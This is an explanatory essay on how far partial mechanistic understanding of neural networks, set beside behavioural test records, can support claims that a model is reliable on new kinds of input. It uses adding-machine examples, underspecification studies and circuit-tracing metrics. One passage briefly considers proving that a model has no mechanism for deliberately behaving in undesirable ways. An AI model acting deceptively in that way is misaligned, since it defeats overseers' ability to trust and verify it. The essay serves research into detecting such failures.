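# Partial Understanding of Neural Networks as Evidence of Reliability on New Kinds of Input

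## What does it mean to vouch for a model on inputs unlike those it was tested on?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the totals and passes the results on. A training procedure sets the weights. It starts with random values, compares the network's outputs with the desired ones on many examples, and adjusts the weights little by little until they match closely. Engineers call the trained network a model. They design the training procedure but not the method the model uses to solve its task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases they do not understand that method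 either.

Developers then test the model, usually on examples from the same collection that they kept out of training. Inputs are in-distribution if their kinds and proportions match those of the training or test inputs, and out-of-distribution if they don't. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. For such a model, a photograph of the same fish under water is a new kind of input that lacks the usual cue.

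A change in how often each kind of input appears can do as much damage. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016) describes a network that multiplied random pairs of 100-digit numbers with under 1% errors, yet failed much more often on numbers that require long carries. One trained copy got 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single-digit numbers wrong when they were padded with leading zeros. Long carries are rare among random numbers. In decimal addition, the chance of a carry running through *k* columns is roughly 1 in 10^*k*. A random test therefore contains almost no long carries, and a user whose numbers often produce them is outside the tested distribution without having done anything unusual.

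Vouching for a model on new kinds of input means giving the people who rely on it grounds to expect correct outputs before the model produces them. Deployed models routinely receive such inputs, because a test set is finite and reflects the day it was compiled, while users bring new subjects and purposes, and some search for inputs that break the model. Training alone does not protect against failures on these inputs, because its objective does not constrain what the model does outside the training distribution, as *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) notes. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) gave the name "underspecification" to this problem, in which one training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on held-out examples but behave very differently in use. Performance on out-of-distribution inputs often drops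 because a network has learned an artefact of its training data, a pattern that happens to predict the right output there, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

### The adding machine

Grounds for vouching for a model can come from two kinds of evidence. A behavioural record is a log of the model's inputs and outputs and of whether each output was right. A mechanistic account describes the internal steps by which the network produces some behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to write such accounts. Sharkey and colleagues set a high standard for it: understanding a network means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal with it.

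A machine that adds two whole numbers could correctly add every ordered pair of three-digit numbers, 810,000 in all, in at least two ways. It could look up each answer in a table, or it could use the carrying routine that children learn at school: add the digits in a column, write down the last digit of the total, and carry a one to the left if the total is ten or more. Even testing all 810,000 pairs wouldn't show which method the machine uses. The difference matters for 4,127 + 2,351, which isn't in the table. The carrying routine would return 6,478, provided that it has a fourth column to work in.

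That proviso matters, because a carrying routine built for exactly three columns would pass every test, look right when its workings were inspected, and still fail on larger numbers. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, came close to building the invented case. Kruthoff trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on part of the 500,500 sums of up to three digits whose total is below 1,000. The two-layer networks reached perfect accuracy. The first layer added the digits column by column, the second worked out which columns were due a carried one, and the network's last block added it. When Kruthoff disabled that block, the networks still got at least 90% of digits right in sums without carries. In columns due a carry, accuracy fell to 14% or lower, and nearly all the wrong digits were exactly one too small.

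So the network had a carrying routine. But when Kruthoff trained new versions with room for longer numbers, again on three-digit sums, they got only 10–15% of six-digit sums right. The parts of a more general routine had formed partway through training, but further training on three-digit sums eroded them. Adding just 100 six-digit sums to the training set produced networks that were nearly perfect on six digits. Describing a three-digit network as "carrying" therefore doesn't establish how it will behave on six-digit sums.

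The same doubt applies to larger models, though the cases are less clear-cut. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* for looking inside models because two models can behave identically while one relies on sound computation and the other on brittle shortcuts. Their example is a standard language task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. In popular datasets for this task, models could often pick the right answer after seeing only one of the two sentences. Later work found that models trained on both sentences do not necessarily use that shortcut, so we can't tell from a high score alone whether a model uses it.

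Now suppose the maker opens the adding machine and can follow only part of it. A carrying routine computes the units and tens digits, but the higher digits come out of a sealed box. The maker has partial understanding, meaning a correct account of some steps but not of the rest of the computation, which is the unexplained remainder.

### How researchers build and check an account

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the usual procedure as a cycle of decomposition, description and validation. Researchers split the network into components, propose what each one does, test the proposal against the model's behaviour, and revise it if the test fails. In a language model, the components are often attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and groups of neurons, which transform the information at one position. A circuit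 is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour.

Researchers mostly validate an explanation of a model by interfering with the model. In an ablation, they replace a component's output with a neutral value, such as zero or the component's average, or with a value from a run on another input, and see what changes. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, used values from other runs to study how language models add. They picked out neurons whose activity tracked the digits in one column. Then they gave the model 347 + 231 (= 578) and replaced the activity of the neurons for the units column with what those neurons had produced for 261 + 512 (= 773). Only the last digit of the output changed, giving 573. In Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion weights, such swaps produced exactly the predicted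 answer in 51% of trials for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

Those sums contained no carries. When Baeumel and colleagues copied in the units activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, the answer that gained most was 572, not 582. The units neurons brought over the new units digit but not the carried 1, so some other part of the network probably handles carries. This is a real case of the half-opened adding machine, because we can partly explain how the network handles the columns but not how it carries.

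Other researchers have looked inside the network for the carry as a causal variable, meaning an intermediate quantity that, when changed, alters the output in the way the account predicts. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested for one in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. The sum 17 + 25 involves a carry and 30 + 47 does not. If a feature of the network stores the carry, then replacing its value during 17 + 25 with its value from 30 + 47 should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. In Llama-3.1 8B, which got 96% of the benchmark's additions right, the best method produced the predicted answer in 65% of such swaps at the most favourable layer. Mueller and colleagues saw only faint signs of a carry variable in this result. They left open whether the model has no such variable or stores it in a form their methods could not detect.

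Both explanations remain possible. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition built on the same benchmark, found that more flexible, non-linear methods located causal variables substantially better. For the other explanation, *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) presents evidence that language models, which write the leading digits of an answer first, guess whether a carry is coming by looking just one digit ahead. That rule works for most sums of two numbers but breaks down when there are several. If a model adds this way, someone who inferred from its correct answers that it carries digits the textbook way would wrongly expect it to succeed on sums of several numbers too.

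Faithfulness is how closely an account reproduces what the model does on a stated set of inputs. For a circuit, Mueller and colleagues compute it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m measures performance of the task, N is the whole network, C is the network with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone matches the network on that measure, and 0 means that it recovers nothing.

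A faithful account can still leave out a great deal. Suppose the adding machine contains both a lookup table and a carrying routine, either of which can produce a three-digit answer on its own. An account that mentions only the table is faithful on three-digit numbers, but it is incomplete. An account is complete to the extent that it includes everything that affects the behaviour in question. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tests completeness by removing the same parts from the circuit and the model, then comparing their average scores on the task. If F is the average score, M the model, C the circuit and K any subset of the circuit's parts, the difference |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should stay small for every K. The table-only account fails this test because removing the table leaves nothing in the account, while the machine can still add.

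Wang and colleagues met this problem in practice when they studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, supplies the last word of a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands a drink to somebody. The right word is Mary, and they proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads that reproduced most of the model's score. They expected the behaviour to collapse when they ablated the heads that copy the name into the output, but the score dropped by only 5%. Other heads took over the copying, and only four of the eight most influential had closely resembled the ablated heads beforehand. The researchers added these backup heads to the circuit, which then passed the completeness test for randomly chosen subsets. A deliberate search still found subsets for which the scores of the circuit and the model differed by 3.09 points, a large gap given that the intact model scored 3.56.

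Both measures were computed on sentences from 15 templates, so a component that stays inactive on all of those sentences but acts on others would not lower either measure. The description of a component can fail in a similar way. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on data in which all the doctors are men and there are no other men. A neuron that responds to doctors then also responds to men, and no input like the training data can show which of the two it detects. Only one of those readings implies that the model assigns gender by profession. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying networks during training, describes the general danger as an illusion of understanding that arises when researchers validate an explanation only on the distribution that produced it. Evidence from inside a model is therefore still limited by the range of inputs used to collect it. An explanation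 of how the model works adds a definite prediction for inputs outside that range, but the prediction may be wrong.

### Three claims about reliability

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that interpretability methods can succeed locally and then fail in deployment because the evidence bears on a different question from the one the claim implies. "The model is reliable" is especially prone to this mismatch because it can mean at least three things. The half-understood adding machine can again serve as an example, this time in an office that adds four-digit numbers.

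One claim is that *this answer is probably right*. The machine has returned 6,478 for 4,127 + 2,351, and the clerk wants to know whether to use it. The relevant evidence is about the steps the machine ran on this input. The maker's account covers the last two digits, 78, but gives no reason to trust the first two, 64, which came from the sealed box.

A manager may care more that *the error rate on this new population is below some figure*. Knowing the mechanism, including its fault, is not enough to establish this, because the error rate also depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose that the box drops the one carried from the hundreds into the thousands whenever the numbers have thousands digits of their own, a fault that no three-digit test could expose. If the last three digits of each number are random, 49.95% of sums need that carry and come out wrong. If the office mostly adds round thousands,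 almost none do. Checking a random sample of the office's own sums would give an estimate of the error rate, within sampling error, without examining the mechanism.

The most demanding claim is that *this class of failure does not occur*. One counterexample refutes it, and no finite list of successes can establish it for an open-ended range of inputs. Sharkey and colleagues discuss a far-reaching version for AI systems, which is that a model has no mechanism that would make it deliberately behave in undesirable ways. They think establishing this would take substantial progress both in splitting networks into parts and in describing the parts, but that weaker versions about specific behaviours may be achievable sooner. The adding machine shows why a weaker version can be easier to establish. If the maker can prove that nothing in the sealed box feeds back into the units and tens columns, then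 the last two digits are never wrong, whatever the box does. That proof does not support the claim that the total is never too small, because that also depends on the digits the box produces.

None of these claims can replace the others. A model with an error rate of one in a million could still make an error that ruins the office, and proof that one kind of failure never happens doesn't show how often other kinds do.

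A partial account of how a model works leaves three questions open. How much does the unexplained part matter on new inputs, where it may do things it never did during testing? Can an incomplete account support better predictions than a record of the model's behaviour, which is usually easier to collect and reflects the whole model, including the parts nobody understands? And how complete must an account be to support a particular claim?

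## How far does a record of past answers reach on its own?

For inputs from the tested population, a behavioural record gives an error rate directly, and the calculation is short.

Suppose a model answers *n* test questions without a mistake, and each question is an independent draw from the population that users will bring. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

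(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 tests with no failures, the bound is 3 failures in 10,000. A single failure among those tests would raise it to about 4.7 in 10,000.

The rule holds only if the tests are independent. If the 10,000 questions are 500 questions in 20 wordings each, and the model gets all the wordings of a question right or wrong together, the bound is closer to 3/500, or 0.6%. The rule also fails if developers keep adjusting a model until it passes a fixed set of tests. And it applies only to the population the questions came from.

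### When the mix of inputs changes

Suppose that 20 of the 10,000 clean tests were sums with long carries, and that such sums make up half of the inputs in deployment. The overall failure rate is the failure rate on each kind of input, weighted by how common that kind is:

overall rate = ½ × (rate on long carries) + ½ × (rate on other sums)

The record includes only 20 tests of long carries, all passed. Solving (1 − p)^20 = 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 14% on the failure rate for these sums. The other 9,980 tests put the bound for ordinary sums at about 0.03%, so the overall failure rate could be about 7%, more than 200 times what the rule of three gave for the original mix. Even a model that fails on one long carry in ten would pass all 20 tests 12% of the time.

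If the testers had drawn 5,000 of their 10,000 questions from each kind and found no errors, they would have restored the 0.03% bound. If the tests include no long carries, there is no bound at all, because the model is just as likely to get the other sums right whether it gets every long carry right or every one wrong.

Small groups are also unreliable for choosing between models. If 100 models guessed at random between two labels, about 25 of them would label both images in a group of two correctly. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes this problem in a comparison of methods for repairing image classifiers that rely on misleading cues. The researchers chose a version of each repaired model by its accuracy on validation data in which some groups had very few images. Those scores consistently overstated accuracy on the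 final test. In one task with photographs of celebrities, they led the researchers to choose a version that generalised worse than another candidate.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Reweighting works when the record contains every kind of input that matters. When a kind is missing, several models may fit the record but treat inputs of that kind differently. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, by D'Amour and colleagues, illustrates this with a textbook model of an epidemic. The model has two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the average length D of an infection. Early on, when almost everybody is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D. Data from those weeks can therefore determine β − 1/D, but not β and D separately.

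An epidemic with a transmission rate β of 0.3 per day and infections lasting 10 days has the same early case counts as one with β = 1.2 per day and infections lasting one day, because both have a growth rate of 0.2, or about 22% a day. The standard equations put the peak at about 30% of the population infected at once in the first case and 1.5% in the second, and no amount of data on early case counts would show which forecast is right.

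McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed how much a neural network's behavior can depend on chance. They trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples. On 9,815 held-out examples, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

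McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentences where a common shortcut fails. A model using this shortcut answers "yes" whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first, so it wrongly infers from "the doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. Guessing would get 50% of these subject-object swaps right. The copies got between 0% and 66.2% right, with a mean of 19%, and their ordinary test scores did not distinguish the best copies from the worst.

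D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in other fields. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training. On ordinary photographs the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on the pixelated ones. The team also trained ten copies of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease. Two of them gave almost equally accurate probabilities for their diagnoses on images from the four camera types used in training, but the accuracy of those probabilities differed clearly on a fifth type.

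In these underspecified tasks, the data fit both a sound rule and a brittle one, and chance can determine which the model learns. A flaw in the data, by contrast, can cause the same error in every model. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Retraining it with a new seed would probably produce the same reliance on the marks, because they do predict the diagnosis in the training data.

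The 100 BERT copies are small by current standards, but the effect also appears in later models. *Position* reviews evidence that near the point at which an ability emerges, random variation between training runs still sorts models into clusters that generalise differently and have different internal mechanisms. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a later finding that the BERT copies relying on word overlap occupy a separate region of the space of possible weights from those attending to sentence structure. The models therefore differ internally, but using that difference to predict behaviour is a further step.

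### Accuracy on the line

Test scores often predict accuracy on new data very well, which they would not do if accidents of training mattered this much everywhere. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. They rescaled both axes with the inverse of the cumulative normal curve (Φ⁻¹), which spreads out accuracies close to 100%. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line accounted for 99.5% of the variation between 1,060 models when the new data were a fresh collection of the same sort of small photographs, and for 98.4% when they were satellite images from later years, scored on the worst-performing region.

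A line of this kind predicts how much accuracy a model will lose. For the fresh photographs, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = 0.842 × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) − 0.216

By this formula, a model with 95% accuracy on the old test should get about 88% on the new one, and a model with 90% should get about 81%.

This is compatible with the results on random seeds. Miller and colleagues compared good models with bad ones, and the large differences between them lie along the line. D'Amour and colleagues compared models with equal scores, so any remaining variation had to lie off it. A buyer can therefore rely on the test score to choose between a strong model and a weak one, but learns much less from it when choosing between two strong ones.

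The line also does not hold for some shifts. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at detecting tumours in tissue slides from familiar hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on slides from a new hospital. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports cases on the same slides, and on four of five other datasets, in which models that were better on familiar data were worse on new data.

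Researchers have since worked out some of the conditions. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrongly labelled training data combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the relationship. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on a misleading cue. In an example from the Stanford HAI article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, a model trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand may call any animal on grass a cow. New photographs expose the mistake only if they break that pairing. When a shift meets the conditions, accuracy on the line disappears. The same team's *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* found that most leading benchmarks still show the line, which suggests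 that they rarely test whether models rely on misleading cues.

A strong correlation between models' accuracy on familiar and new data can hide a large subset of the new data where the correlation is negative. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to detect whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from a hospital system absent from training. Across models, accuracy on familiar hospitals and accuracy on the new one had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then searched for the subset of new images with the lowest possible correlation. They found 55,000 images, 77% of the total, for which the correlation was −0.60, meaning that models that did better on familiar hospitals tended to do worse on these images.

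Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues measured the correlation on models that had played no part in the search, and the result survived in weaker form when these models and those used in the search had different architectures. This is evidence against the objection that a search through so many images will turn up any pattern. Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost none, so the subset isn't simply a collection of hard cases. The effect varies greatly between datasets. For one collection of photographs, paintings and sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation held only 6% of the images.

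It is also unclear how far the result carries over to general-purpose models. For models trained on a broad range of images and text, the team found positive correlations on the selected subsets, between 0.62 and 1.00. They warn against taking this as a sign of robustness, because such models may have seen these public datasets in training, or may never have trained on either the "familiar" or the "new" images. Small changes to the input can still make language models less accurate. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports that accuracy on sentences like the one about Mary, John and the drink fell from 98% to 71% when researchers reworded them.

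### Agreement between models

To use accuracy on the line, a developer needs correct answers for some of the new data to check whether there is a line and where it runs. Baek and colleagues removed this requirement for neural networks by measuring how often pairs of networks gave the same answer, whether or not it was correct. They plotted agreement on new data against agreement on familiar data. Where accuracy fell on a line, agreement did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and position. A developer can therefore fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate a model's accuracy on new data from its known accuracy on familiar data. Where the pattern held, the average error of these estimates was at most two percentage points.

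A developer can also get some warning that the method may not work. On the tissue slides, where accuracy was unpredictable, a straight line accounted for only 23% of the variation in agreement, and a developer could have seen that without labelling any slides. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) later compared ten ways of predicting accuracy on unlabelled data, including this one, using 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. Most worked well on artificial damage such as added noise or fog but generally failed on natural shifts, which are the ones that users bring.

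One reason is that models can agree on a mistake. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that agreement may even rise on new data while the predictions are consistently wrong. In an extreme case, the BERT copies were given sentences like "the senators were helped by the managers" and nearly always concluded that the senators helped the managers. No copy got more than about 4% of such passive sentences right. Since there were only two possible answers, any two copies must have agreed on more than 90% of these sentences. They agreed about as often on ordinary examples, where they were right 84% of the time.

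Combining models from different companies does not remove the problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four models from OpenAI and Anthropic all gave wrong answers to six of 46 graduate-level science questions. The sample is too small to estimate how common this is, but it shows that agreement across companies does not guarantee a right answer.

### Extending the record with stress tests

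Testers can also look for inputs that an ordinary test set lacks. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three test designs. A stratified test scores each kind of input separately, so the adding machine would get one score for sums with carries and another for sums without. A shifted test draws inputs from a new distribution, such as four-digit numbers. A contrastive test changes one input slightly and checks that the output changes as it should. For example, adding one to 2,351 should add one to the total, so a tester can catch some mistakes without knowing the correct sum.

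The rule of three also applies when testers can draw random examples of a kind of input they have named. If a model handles 3,000 random subject-object swaps without a mistake, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for such swaps is 0.1%. This is often the quickest way to test for a known danger, and it requires no theory of how the model works.

But success in one stress test may not carry over to another. D'Amour and colleagues found only weak correlations between scores on different kinds of image damage among the 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. Each danger needs its own test, and researchers have to think of the danger before they can test for it. They wrote the swapped sentences because they already suspected the word-overlap shortcut.

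Choosing unusual inputs is a poor substitute for such a suspicion. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues picked the new images that least resembled the training images, as measured by a separate vision model, they did not find the subsets on which better models did worse. They also asked AI models to describe what set the images in those subsets apart, and got no consistent answer. Some cues networks use may have no description a person would recognise. The researchers point out that AI systems can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray using features people have so far been unable to see.

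### Failures too rare to count

Even with a perfectly representative set of tests, the rule of three requires an impractical amount of testing when the tolerable failure rate is very low. Aircraft regulators, for instance, expect catastrophic failures of critical systems to occur less than about once in a billion hours of flight. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one system or 342 years for a thousand running side by side. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, made the general case that testing can't feasibly demonstrate such low failure rates in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

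AI models can produce test answers faster than aircraft software can accumulate flight hours. Three billion additions are easy to run, and an ordinary calculator program can check them. For most other tasks, checking the answers is the bottleneck. If an automatic checker misses half of the mistakes at random, the bound on the error rate only doubles. But if the checker tends to be wrong in the same ways as the model, it may miss every mistake of a particular kind, and then a clean record puts no bound on how often that kind occurs.

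If several systems fail independently, comparing their answers could support a claim of a very low failure rate with less testing. Two such systems that each fail once in 100,000 answers would fail together once in ten billion. Butler and Finelli objected that engineers cannot assume independence, and that confirming it at such low rates would take as much testing as the original claim. The same caution applies to language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often choose the same wrong answer, and do so more when both are accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

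Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If an observer starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate, treating all values as equally plausible, then after *t* hours without failure the chance of the system surviving another *s* hours is t/(t + s). On this reasoning alone, a system that has run for ten years without failing has an even chance of running for ten more.

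An observer can justify greater confidence only by starting with reasons beyond the record. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that a model fails once in 100,000 answers or once in a billion. The model would pass 10,000 tests without a failure about 90% of the time at the higher failure rate and almost always at the lower one. Passing them all therefore raises the engineer's confidence in the lower rate only from 50% to about 52.5%. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether other evidence, such as the system's structure and the quality of the engineering, could justify the remaining confidence. They concluded that combining this evidence with tests let engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not enough to reach the most demanding targets.

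## How much of a neural network do current accounts explain?

Knowing how a model works could provide evidence of reliability that tests alone cannot, but published figures for how much researchers know vary widely. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. In October 2026, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job. The first figure is a share of prompts and the second a share of neurons, and neither is a share of what the model does, so the difference between them doesn't show how much understanding improved in those 19 months.

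### Shares of a score

Researchers who propose a circuit usually report its faithfulness, F. Suppose a model gets 95% of multiple-choice questions right, the circuit on its own gets 81%, and the model with every component ablated scores 25%, which is chance. Then F = (81 − 25) / (95 − 25) = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the model's above-chance score. The circuit may contain far fewer than 80% of the components, and it may get different questions wrong from the full model. F can exceed 1 when the circuit leaves out components that lower the model's score.

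The result also depends on what the score measures. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) searched for the part of a model, at each size, that best approximates the full output. A small part, mostly from the early layers, was enough to reproduce the model's most likely next words. A circuit can therefore score well on the top answer even if it leaves out most of the network.

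*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats faithfulness, completeness and sparsity (how few components a circuit uses) as separate properties, and classifies the junctions in a circuit as logic gates. At an OR gate, either of two inputs is enough. The adding machine with both a lookup table and a carrying routine has such a gate. A search that discards every component whose removal does no harm may discard the table first, then keep the routine because it has become essential. The circuit it returns is then incomplete because it lacks the table.

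Interchange intervention accuracy is a narrower measure of how often swapping a causal variable's value between runs produces the predicted output. The 65% for the carry feature in Llama-3.1 8B is one such measurement.

The score on these swaps needs a baseline. Of the 100 pairs of units digits, 45 add up to ten or more, so two randomly chosen sums have the same carry about half the time (0.45² + 0.55² ≈ 0.505). When they do, the account predicts that the swap won't change the answer. Swapping a feature that has no influence never changes the answer, so such a feature would score about 50% on random swaps in a model that adds correctly. Even a perfect score applies only to the variable that the researchers swapped.

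### Shares of internal activity

At each token (a word or part of one), a layer of a language model produces a list of thousands of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a few active features, which are often easier to interpret, and then rebuilds the list from them. The share of variance it reconstructs is

1 − (mean squared distance from the activity to its reconstruction) / (mean squared distance from the activity to its average)

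A score of 0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means they are perfect. Because the distances are squared, a score of 0.7 still leaves a typical error √0.3, or about 55%, as large as the error from guessing the average. The measure also weights each quantity by how much it varies, which may have little to do with how much it affects the output.

Loss recovered comes closer to the output. Researchers put the reconstruction in place of the real activity, let the model continue, and measure its loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the actual next token. They compare the result with the loss when they blank out the layer entirely:

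loss recovered = (blanked loss − loss with reconstruction) / (blanked loss − original loss)

Blanking a layer can raise the loss so much that a high score is easy to reach. If the loss is 2 originally, 10 with the layer blanked and 2.4 with the reconstruction, the autoencoder recovers 95%. But if loss is measured in nats, as is usual, a rise of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about a third less probability than before. Neither measure depends on whether anybody can interpret the features.

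### One account, five scores

Suppose a small network adds any two numbers from 0 to 99 without error. One layer separately stores the total of the tens digits, the last digit of the answer, and whether the units column carries. Later layers only assemble the answer from these three quantities. The carry makes up 1% of the variance in the layer's activity. A researcher describes the other two quantities perfectly but misses the carry, so the reconstruction of the layer replaces it with its average value. Because 45% of sums carry, that average is slightly closer to "no carry", and the later layers process every sum as if nothing carried.

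| Measure | Share of what | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Variance reconstructed | variation in the layer's activity | 99% |
| Interchange intervention accuracy for the last digit | swaps with the predicted result | 100% |
| Quantities with an identified job | the three stored quantities | 67% |
| Faithfulness on all sums | correct answers | 55% |
| Faithfulness on sums with a units carry | correct answers | 0% |

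The faithfulness scores are based on the assumption that the network gets nothing right when the layer is blank. Only the last row would warn a user whose sums nearly always carry, and a researcher wouldn't compute it without first thinking of carries as a separate case.

### Circuit tracing

The method behind the "quarter of prompts" figure explains one output at a time. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first trained a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It predicts the output of a model's neuron layers using a small number of active features in place of the neurons. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. For a smaller 18-layer model, the error was 11.5%.

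The team then ran the smaller model with the transcoder in place of its neurons. The modified model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. These were only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, so the 50% figure doesn't apply to text in general.

Errors add up from layer to layer, so for each prompt they wanted to explain, Ameisen and colleagues added the missing activity back in as "error nodes". They also copied the original model's attention patterns, which determine where information moves between tokens. The result reproduces the model's output exactly, but this isn't evidence of understanding, because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss. The researchers compare the result to an approximation of a curve around one point, which can be exact there and drift away from the curve elsewhere.

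The result is a graph of which features influenced which others in producing the output. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". It also showed that the Dallas features contributed to "Austin" directly. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

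Ameisen and colleagues scored their graphs in two ways. Completeness measures how much of the influence on the important nodes comes from features or input tokens rather than error nodes. The replacement score measures how much influence travels from input to output without passing through any error node. On one prompt, a graph built from a simpler type of transcoder scored 0.78 for completeness but only 0.37 for replacement. As a rough illustration of how this can happen, if 78% of the influence is explained at each step, only 0.78⁴, or 37%, is explained throughout four steps. The main type of transcoder, which needs fewer steps, scored 0.80 and 0.61 on the same prompt.

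Cutting a graph down to make it readable reduces its coverage. One graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, which fell to 0.70 when it was cut to 55 nodes and to 0.58 at 27. The simplified diagrams that illustrate the findings are smaller still. The team chose not to score them because they omit necessary but dull parts, such as features that indicate that a prompt is about mathematics.

These scores leave out some of the computation. The graphs take the attention patterns as given, so when Haiku picked option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the "B" to a feature marking the correct option but didn't show how the model had identified that option. The graphs also omit inactive features, although the answer can depend on what keeps a feature inactive. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default until a familiar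 name suppresses them. When the researchers scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

Lindsey and colleagues chose the prompts and judged which explanations were satisfying, so "about a quarter" does not estimate the share of users' prompts they could explain. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Saying that they understood a quarter of Haiku would therefore overstate how much they explained by an unknown factor.

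### Descriptions in plain language

A newer method produces readable descriptions of a network's activity instead of a wiring diagram. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used two copies of the model under study. The first receives the activity of a single layer at a single token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, cut off at that layer, receives only the text and is trained to reconstruct the activity. After preliminary training on summaries, the pair reconstructed 30–40% of the variance. Further training, which rewarded the first copy for text that allowed accurate reconstruction, raised this to 60–80%.

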